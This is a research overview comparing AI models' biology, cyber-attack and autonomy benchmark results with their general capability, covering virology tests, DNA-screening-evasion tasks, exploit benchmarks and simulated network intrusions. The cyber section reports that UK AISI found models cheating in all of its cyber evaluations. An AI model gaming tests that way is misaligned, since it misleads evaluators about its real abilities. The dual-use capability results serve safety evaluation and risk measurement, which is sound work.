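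Comparing models with human experts bears most directly on harm, because it measures them against a fixed level of skill rather than against other models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) groups its capture-the-flag tasks by the skill they require: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. RE-Bench sets a score of 1 at the level of human experts, and Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach it around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

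An expert baseline depends heavily on who the experts were, how much time they had, and what tools they could use. It is also little help in judging pace or deciding which model to test first. On the virology test, the experts averaged 22.1%, which is low enough that a model could beat them and still score below what its general index predicts.

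## Biology

Models now outscore human experts on most written biology tests. But in the largest public laboratory trial, beginners with access to AI models were no more likely to finish the work than beginners with only the internet. Whether biology scores lead or lag general capability depends on how closely the test resembles practical work and on the baseline used for comparison.

### Knowledge

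Multiple-choice knowledge tests are the biology evaluations furthest from practical work. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight benchmarks, including parts of LAB-Bench and the biology questions in MMLU, GPQA and WMDP. RAND's *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025) tested 39 models, also on eight benchmarks. In results that Ho and Berg collected from these and other studies, models mostly scored below experts in early 2023 and clearly above them on most of the tests by mid-2025.

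In RAND's study, models' scores on some knowledge tests fell after tuning removed their safeguards. Removing refusals should either raise a score or leave it unchanged, so the tuning probably damaged something else. Testers who modify a model to measure everything it knows may therefore underrate it.

The best models now answer most of these questions correctly, so much of their progress is hard to see in an average score. Suppose all the leading models get the same 80 of 100 questions right, and a new model also gets 12 of the other 20 right, where its predecessor got 4. Its score on those 20 questions has tripled, but its total has risen only from 84 to 92.

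A later RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), uses item response theory to estimate the difficulty of individual tasks. For tasks with the same slope, the information a result gives about a model is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. A task that a model passes 98% of the time therefore gives about a thirteenth as much information as one it passes half the time.

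Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but some still do. Recent gains are mainly on difficult tasks that, in theory, bear on real-world risk, so progress may matter more for safety than the nearly flat averages suggest. However, this pattern is partly unavoidable, because models cannot improve on tasks they already pass. The link between the difficult tasks and real-world risk is also theoretical rather than measured.

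The method also needs many models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that if nearly all models pass a task, or nearly all fail it, its estimated difficulty drifts towards infinity. If a task splits the models perfectly, its estimated slope does not converge. Both problems are more likely in small samples, so a task may appear to separate the newest models sharply only by chance.

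Models outscore human experts on most biology knowledge tests, but there is no good evidence that their biology capability is ahead of or behind their general capability. Among the open models of 2024, WMDP biology scores rose in step with general scores. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, says that trends in biology match those in other domains, but gives no figures for the comparison. Saturated tests could not show whether biology capability has recently moved ahead of general capability or fallen behind it. Tests of more open-ended biology are far from saturated. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* reports modest pass rates on life-science tasks, with the best results in synthesising, communicating and interpreting evidence.

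### Troubleshooting

The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to practice. Its 322 questions cover dual-use laboratory methods, which can serve both medicine and misuse, but leave out overtly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out every true one, so a random guess has at most a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

This scoring rule magnifies small improvements. On a question with six statements, someone with an independent 78% chance of judging each statement correctly has a 23% chance of getting the whole question right. At 90% per statement, that chance rises to 53%. These results are close to the scores of human experts and the best recent model, respectively, so a modest difference in accuracy per statement could explain why the model scores more than twice as high.

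According to Cai, GPT-4o matched the median virologist, even though the virologists answered questions in their own narrow fields. Justen measured OpenAI's o3 at twice the experts' score on the questions without images. In April 2026, SecureBio assessed a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full test. The model outscored every other model SecureBio had tested and every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outscored all the experts.

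These results use different measures (a rank among experts, a score on text-only questions and a score on the full test), so they cannot be combined into a single trend. The rank among experts also cannot go any higher, although GPT-5.5 still gets nearly half the questions wrong. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* calls measuring abilities beyond those of any human expert a pressing and neglected problem.

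Developers can filter the most dangerous subjects out of training data, which might make models weakest on those subjects. Two more SecureBio tests, built on the same pattern, allow a rough check of this. The table compares GPT-5.5's scores with expert scores from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | Experts |
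|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | 32.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology methods with dual-use potential | 52.0% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on pathogens of special concern | 64.7% | 31.0% |

The model's odds of a correct answer were 2.7 times the experts' odds in molecular biology, 3.8 times in virology and 4.1 times on pathogens of special concern. These ratios are rough because experts often answered only some of the questions, but they don't suggest that the model lags on the more hazardous subjects. SecureBio nevertheless refers to the model's "blind spots on dual-use topics", though it gives no score for them. Its biologists spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions and found that refusals made it hard to judge the full extent of the models' knowledge.

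Newer models do not always do better on rare knowledge. On World Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended questions that only a handful of specialists could answer, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. The older GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, but it refused about 16% of the test. If it would have answered only a third of the refused questions correctly, the two models are about level.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, a troubleshooting test, compared with 54% for experts. Models' lead over experts is therefore clear in virology but not in troubleshooting as a whole. Determining whether models also troubleshoot better than their general capability predicts would require comparing these scores with a general index.

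### SecureBio's biology index

Much of the data needed to compare biology scores with general capability already exists. SecureBio's public dashboard, "Trends in Biology", covers models from nine companies over more than three years on more than a dozen measures. SecureBio runs each test in the same configuration for every model and combines the results into a Bio Capabilities Index, built by the same method as the ECI.

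No published study appears to compare the two indices. Across three years of releases, the raw correlation would probably be high, so a partial correlation controlling for release date would be more informative.

As with Epoch AI's domain indices, the comparison would provide little evidence about whether biology capability is improving faster than general capability. How refusals are handled also matters, because Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on pathogens of special concern.

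### Agent tasks

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could carry out biological work on a computer rather than answer questions about it. The benchmark has three tasks: designing DNA fragments that will join into a longer sequence, disguising a sequence from DNA suppliers' screening, and programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. Software checks the results and gives partial credit. The scores below are averages over ten runs, excluding attempts the model refused.

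| Model | Fragment design | Screening evasion | Robot program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%† | Refused | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70%† | Refused | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | Refused | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71%† | Refused (over 90%) | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Human experts | 33% | 22% | 20% |

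† The model refused at least half of the attempts.

On average, the four models that attempted screening evasion did worse on it than on the other tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to novelty, because published instructions exist for fragment design and robot programming but not for screening evasion. But screening evasion also has more requirements than fragment design, and experts found it harder, so difficulty may explain much of the gap.

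Even on the two well-documented tasks, fragment design and robot programming, the models rank differently. The rank correlation between the tasks, calculated from the table, is about −0.35. With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.85 to 0.47, so the two skills may not be negatively related. But the whole interval is below 0.73, the median correlation Epoch found between pairs of ordinary benchmarks. Refusals and near-perfect scores probably account for part of the difference. Without the three models that refused at least half of the fragment task, the correlation is still about −0.2, but only five models remain.

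All eight models beat the median expert on every task they attempted, although the baseline was very low. The experts were biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming, and each had up to five hours per task. Liu and colleagues publish the models' percentiles among the experts, which imply roughly how the experts scored. On fragment design, seven of the 12 experts must have scored about zero, four about 75% and one full marks, which matches both the published average and its standard error. The median expert on that task therefore scored about zero, so any model that got something right would have done better.

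Liu and colleagues suspect that the coding format lowered the experts' scores. A biologist would normally design fragments with dedicated software or by hand, and several of the experts lost marks through programming errors. The models therefore lead on this benchmark partly because they are better at programming.

Experiments in a real laboratory give the robot task some support. In three experiments, the older model o4-mini corrected its robot programs using photographs of the robot's deck and any error messages, both supplied by a person. All three experiments produced the intended DNA. The success rate was higher than in simulation, perhaps because the model did not always check its own work in the simulated runs.

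GPT-5.5 set a record on the virology test. It matched or exceeded GPT-5.4 on every ABC-Bench task but set no records there. SecureBio found that the model's biological reasoning was strong but that it made simple mistakes, such as indenting a Python program incorrectly. SecureBio also ran ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which agents use specialised protein-design software. After allowing for refusals, it found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models, but the refusals left few attempts to judge.

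These results suggest that models' agent work lags behind their question answering on novel tasks but is already very good on documented ones. The results can't show whether agent work also lags behind general capability, because nobody has estimated how difficult the tasks are on a general scale. Screening evasion, the task most directly tied to misuse, would be the most useful to place on that scale, but four of the eight models refused all or nearly all of it.

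### Novices answering questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues also ran an uplift study with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. Participants worked on problems from eight benchmarks for up to 13 hours.

| Task | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
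| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Fragment design (ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

With models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about three and a half times. The paper's headline figure, that they were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, falling short only in molecular biology.

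Long-Form Virology, the exception in the table, is a design task. Both groups received the published paper it was based on, and access to models made no clear difference. Zhang, Knight and colleagues think the paper provided much of the help that a model would otherwise have given. If so, models helped on the other tasks mainly by finding and supplying knowledge. However, the organisers also left out part of the instructions for Long-Form Virology, which makes its result less reliable.

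On most benchmarks, the best model working alone did better than novices using models. In molecular biology, for example, a model alone scored 49.2% and the assisted novices scored 25.3%. The novices often deferred to the models, so the trial partly measured how faithfully they passed on a model's answers. The trial is therefore less independent of the benchmarks than one might expect of a trial with people.

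Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception. Assisted novices scored 27.8% on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues attribute the higher score to the exchange between person and model, but a few participants had found the full questions online, which could also have raised it.

### Novices in the laboratory

Earlier hands-on studies of AI assistance were either short or had ten or fewer participants. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the internet. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and did not know which participants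 had access to the models.

The main outcome was completion of the core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the group with models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%; Hong and colleagues report P = 0.759). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from roughly 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the models. The trial therefore gives no evidence that models helped people finish, but it does not rule out that they nearly doubled the completion rate.

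Smaller measures, however, favoured the group with models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, reports that this group did better on 16 of 17 steps. If the steps were independent and models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about once in 7,000 trials. But the same people took all the steps, and someone who completes one is more likely to complete the next, so a few able participants in one group could raise its results on nearly every step.

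Hong and colleagues estimate that, across the tasks, models made success 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A real effect of that size should compound over a long procedure. Over two independent core tasks, it would double the completion rate, which is already a slightly larger increase than fits comfortably with the main result. The benefit was therefore probably smaller, or limited to steps that did not determine who finished.

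Both novice trials used models from about the same period, so differences in model quality are unlikely to explain why assistance helped so much with written and computer tasks and so little with laboratory work. One obvious possible explanation is that laboratory work requires manual skill. Another is that a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it, whereas a benchmark question supplies the relevant facts. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two trials, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to base the debate on empirical evidence.

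*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that expert uplift matters more for existential risk than novice uplift and will come first, because someone who can already do the practical work needs less from a model. Some evidence for this comes from a written planning exercise that Anthropic ran with PhD-level biologists. Participants with models scored 0.64 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, although the graders judged none of the plans fully viable. There appears to be no comparable trial of experts doing laboratory work. The novice trial is still the relevant one for rules such as Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards, which concerns help to people with basic technical backgrounds.

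In biology, models' ability to help with physical laboratory work lags most clearly behind their scores on written tests. In one trial, models that approached or exceeded expert scores on written tests gave beginners no measurable advantage in completing the core laboratory work. The lag may have narrowed since, because newer models are considerably more capable, but the trial has not been repeated with them. Measuring how much models help with laboratory work as their general capability increases would require running the same trial with several generations of models.

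## Cyber attack skill

Scores on cyber tests jumped in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic gave a group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared at about the same time. Both models scored above the earlier trend. There is much less evidence that their cyber skill also outpaced their general capability. Most of that evidence suggests that cyber skill rose together with programming skill, and that both rose faster than scientific knowledge.

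### Epoch's cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a domain index, the Cyber ECI. The best models' Cyber ECI scores had risen roughly linearly since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Both leads are measured against the past trend in cyber skill, so they can't show whether cyber skill moved ahead of general capability. The two intervals overlap, but the difference between the models may be more certain than the overlap suggests, because an error in the trend line would shift both leads in the same direction.

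Some of the public argument about Mythos Preview came from people confusing two versions. Testers first used an early version, whose cyber skill was very close to GPT-5.5's. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger.

The size of the lead depends on a few hard tests. Mythos Preview made its largest gains on UK AISI's simulated networks, on a set of financial programs that real attackers had robbed, and on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test the ability to build exploits. It scored so close to the maximum on two older tests, Cybench and CyberGym, that they could show little difference between it and GPT-5.5.

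Setting the maximum score for a cyber test takes some judgement. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the kind of exploit the test demands, so Epoch treated 65% as full marks, and a raw score of 50% counts as 77%. Epoch reports that any maximum of 50% or more would have given similar results. The benchmarks also allow different numbers of attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 independent attempts. The fit can treat a test that allows more attempts as an easier test, provided every model had the same number of attempts.

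Epoch AI has since raised the number of cyber benchmarks added to the index to 34. Part of the increase may come from how Epoch counts benchmarks, since it treats each difficulty tier of UK AISI's tasks as a separate one.

### Building exploits and finding flaws

Most benchmarks in the June index measure exploit development, in which the model is given a flaw to exploit. An attacker without a known flaw must first find one, and the evidence for a jump in that skill is weaker.

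Epoch AI says every benchmark for finding flaws in source code is saturated, so it looked at public records of vulnerabilities instead. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious new entries was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview and with a lot of new spending. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. A company that scans several times as much code will find more flaws even if the model is no better than the last.

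Older models were already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate its Mythos Preview model. Recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program, though. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools had. But curl may have had few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would have found little.

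A test by the security firm XBOW gives more reason to think the skill itself improved. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. XBOW described Mythos Preview's precision as unprecedented for the number of tokens used, so using more tokens probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

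Epoch thinks the model's main advantages in this work are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Both may come from its skill at building exploits, since a working exploit confirms that a suspected flaw is real.

### Whether general capability jumped too

To show that cyber skill moved ahead of general capability, researchers need both scores for the same model. The early version of Mythos Preview has a Cyber ECI but too few ordinary benchmark results for a general ECI. Anthropic tracked the model with its own version of the ECI, but according to *Epoch AI*, an online summary of the method, this version relies mostly on internal benchmarks and its scores aren't comparable with the public ones.

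Software engineering skill is a rough substitute for a measure of general capability. UK AISI calculated that the time horizons METR measures on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. If METR's series had about ten leading models spread evenly over the period, that change would put Mythos Preview about two months ahead of the software trend, compared with 7 months ahead on the Cyber ECI. The two scales differ, and rounding alone could move the two-month estimate by a month either way, but cyber skill seems to have jumped further than software skill.

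CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers more subjects. CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, gave five models the same cyber, programming and science tests. The table shows their percentage scores, except on three mathematics tests where every model scored 95% or more.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 | No score |
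| CTF-Archive-Diamond (capture the flag) | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 89.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 83.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 74.5 | 73.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.9 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 90.4 |

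Mythos Preview's odds of success were about twice those of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on both cyber tests and 2.6 times as high on PortBench. On the other three tests, they were about 1.3 times as high. PortBench is unpublished, so developers are unlikely to have trained on its tasks, and scores on it are further from the maximum than scores on SWE-bench Verified. Whatever made Mythos Preview better at cyber tasks also seems to have made it better at difficult programming, but barely better at science.

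Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits and slightly behind it at capture the flag, though the second gap is within the margin of error. Mythos Preview will therefore score higher on an index made mostly of exploit tests, but the two could score about the same on one made mostly of capture-the-flag tasks.

An earlier set of results also links cyber skill to programming. In late 2025, CAISI published scores for seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The rank correlations below are calculated from those scores.

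| Cyber test | With SWE-bench Verified (programming) | With GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting flaws in web applications) | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Cybench (capture the flag) | 0.56 | 0.18 |

Seven models are far too few for precise figures, and three of them came from DeepSeek. But scores on both cyber tests track programming scores more closely than science scores, and a single general index would not show this difference.

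### Longer tasks and simulated networks

UK AISI separately tracks cyber progress by time horizon, the length of task that models can complete. Its May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, uses short, self-contained tasks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the faster rate by 5.9.

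The faster estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but it is unclear by how much because the suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. In the same set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 80% success only on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. It wasn't the best cyber model of its time, but even starting from twice that horizon, seven months of growth at the February rate would give a horizon of about an hour and a half. AISI does not know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

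Another study supports the earlier pace but does not cover the jump. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research measured horizons on 291 tasks, with the help of ten security professionals, and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The newest models tested, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, came out before Mythos Preview.

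AISI tests longer attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The April version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. This is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better at the task, since two equally able models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending either network.

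AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. They expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved it. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its own. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

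A change from no successes to complete success may look more sudden than the underlying progress was. If a model must pass 20 stages to complete an attack, it succeeds 12% of the time with a 90% chance at each stage, and 82% of the time with a 99% chance. The two newest models both have pass rates of 100%, so pass rates no longer separate them, but time and cost do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

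AISI ran the test without the models' usual safeguards, and nobody responded to the intrusions. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems more easily than intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But AISI describes the results as the minimum the models can do, because better tools or a human partner might have helped.

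Zero Energy is a single network, but other tests also show a large gain between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its odds of success were about 3.5 times as high. OpenAI (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. These results only compare cyber scores with earlier cyber scores, so, like Epoch's 7-month figure, they don't show whether cyber skill has outpaced general capability.

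### Open-weight models as a second test

Another way to compare cyber skill with general capability is to measure how many months open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the leading closed models in each. If a model lags by eight months in general capability but only four in cyber, it is better at cyber than its general capability would suggest. Measuring both lags in months, based on release dates, avoids comparing scores on two different scales.

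CAISI scores models on a scale where every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three. A model with an even chance of solving a task would succeed about three times in four with 200 more points, and about ten times in eleven with 400 more. In spring 2026, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1260, Opus 4.6 at 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at 800. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

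DeepSeek V4 Pro's cyber score is about what its overall score predicts. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, Opus 4.6 solved 46% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 mini, with an overall score of 749, solved 32%. Interpolating between their odds predicts 35% for a model with DeepSeek's overall score of 800, and DeepSeek solved 32%. However, CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the rest statistically, which may have pulled the result towards the model's general level.

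GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, seems slightly more capable in cyber than overall. CAISI judged its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and its cyber capability to that of Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The 15 benchmarks behind the overall scale appear to include four cyber tests, so a scale without them might show a larger difference. But new leading models appear only every month or two, so a two-month difference could reflect which models were available for comparison. On CTF-Archive-Diamond alone, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, somewhat below Opus 4.6.

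In the table above, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score within about two points of each other on every programming and science test, but GLM-5.2 scores seven points higher on capture the flag. The gap is not quite large enough to rule out chance. If it is real, even these two very similar models would need separate cyber tests.

Open-weight models had the opposite profile in 2025. That September, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were furthest behind the best US models in cyber and software engineering. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on GPQA and two mathematics tests but lower on both cyber tests. Differences in test difficulty can't easily explain this reversal, so Kimi's cyber skill probably lagged behind its general capability.

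UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the institute's own tests to measure the gap. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier, and on simulated networks it performed like one released almost seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks cyber skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Lyptus Research's figure of 5.7 months falls between the two GLM-5.2 results.

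AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months is not directly comparable with a gap on Epoch's general index. AISI uses its own private tasks and gives every model the same token limit, while Epoch's index combines many public benchmarks from several sources. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to such benchmarks, which would make the general gap look smaller than it is. Equal token limits also don't account for price. At the prices AISI cites, one attempt at a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus.

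A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in skill. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, it matched the best models of February on short tasks, but Mythos Preview had come out in April and scored well over twice as high on ExploitBench. The lag will keep growing until an open-weight model reaches Mythos Preview's level, so AISI's finding doesn't predict how soon that will happen. According to Fakti, AISI thinks that in 2027 open-weight models may match the skill shown on Zero Energy.

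### Why cyber might run ahead

AISI increasingly sees cyber skill as a by-product of general improvement in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Customers pay for programming skill, and finding or exploiting a flaw requires it. CAISI's results fit this explanation, because Mythos Preview's largest advantage over Opus 4.8 was on PortBench. If the explanation is right, much of cyber's lead over general capability comes from programming's lead over other skills, and a programming index would predict cyber scores better than a general one.

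Cyber tasks may also be unusually easy to train on. Reinforcement learning needs a way to check whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can check within seconds whether a model has recovered the hidden text in a capture-the-flag task, whereas checking a laboratory procedure can take days. This could help explain why cyber skill has advanced faster than practical biology. It is a weaker explanation for a lead over general capability, because computers can check answers in mathematics and ordinary programming just as easily. Outsiders also can't tell how much cyber skill comes from deliberate training and how much is a side effect of other training.

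Larger token budgets raise cyber scores. UK AISI, working with Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. In Lyptus Research's study, raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress, more than Mythos Preview's lead on the Cyber ECI. Comparing models tested with different budgets could therefore produce a false lead of that size.

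But token budgets can't fully explain the cyber results. UK AISI held the limit at 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculated its doubling times, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still exceeded the trend. It has also tested larger budgets in software engineering, mathematics, academic tasks and healthcare, and concluded that fixed limits can hide capability there too. Larger budgets would therefore put cyber ahead of general capability only if testers allowed more tokens in cyber than elsewhere, or if cyber tasks benefited more from extra tokens.

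The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. A knowledge test such as the cyber part of WMDP would probably have missed most of the jump. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that models answered about 70% of security questions correctly but succeeded in only 20% to 40% of contests where they attacked and defended at once. Results in those contests varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on how models were paired with supporting software.

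High scores on practical tests can also have other causes. UK AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could inflate results if testers don't catch it. When a test uses known flaws, a model may also have seen those flaws, or published exploits for them, in training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The rebuilt test may be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the model had memorised anything. But Mythos Preview's lead is based partly on ExploitBench, and it might also be smaller on flaws that no model could have seen.

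## Autonomy and AI research skill

Most of the evidence on autonomy comes from METR's published time horizons. On self-contained software tasks, these horizons follow general capability closely. METR found in 2025 that models were much weaker at operating a computer through its screen than at software tasks, and they remain weaker at research tasks that depend on judgement. Since early 2026, the best models have been too capable for METR's tests to measure precisely.

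### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It times people with relevant expertise on each task, or estimates the time if nobody has completed it. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model then attempts every task about eight times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

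Here, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The average β on METR's original tasks was about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by 1.8. With that value, a model with a four-hour horizon has a 77% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a 16-hour one. Its 80% horizon is about 48 minutes.

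A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that represent four hours of human work, and the model may take far more or far less time to do them. METR (2026) lists the idea that such a model can work alone for four hours among the common misreadings of its results.

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated METR's time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost in a straight line outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

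*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 40 minutes for o1, released 21 months later. Nearly all of that gain came in the easy range. Claude Opus 4.6, released 14 months after o1, reached about 12 hours. If Fithian is right, a plot of horizons understates how much skill growth has sped up since o1.

### Horizons and the general index

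Ho and colleagues tested how well general capability predicts time horizons. They fitted a straight line from their capability score to the logarithm of the horizon, using a random 60% of the models with both figures, and checked it on the rest. Their account implies about 26 models in all, which leaves only about ten for the check. The fit had an R² of 0.85, meaning that the capability score explained about 85% of the variation in log horizons. The line is

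horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability on the paper's own scale. It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 46 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5, very close to Lee's figures of 4 minutes, 40 minutes and 3 hours. But some or all of these models may have helped to fix the line.

The horizon doubles with each 0.19-unit increase in C, or about 4.5 points on the public ECI scale. When the index launched, Epoch AI gave a similar rule of thumb of about 5 ECI points per doubling.

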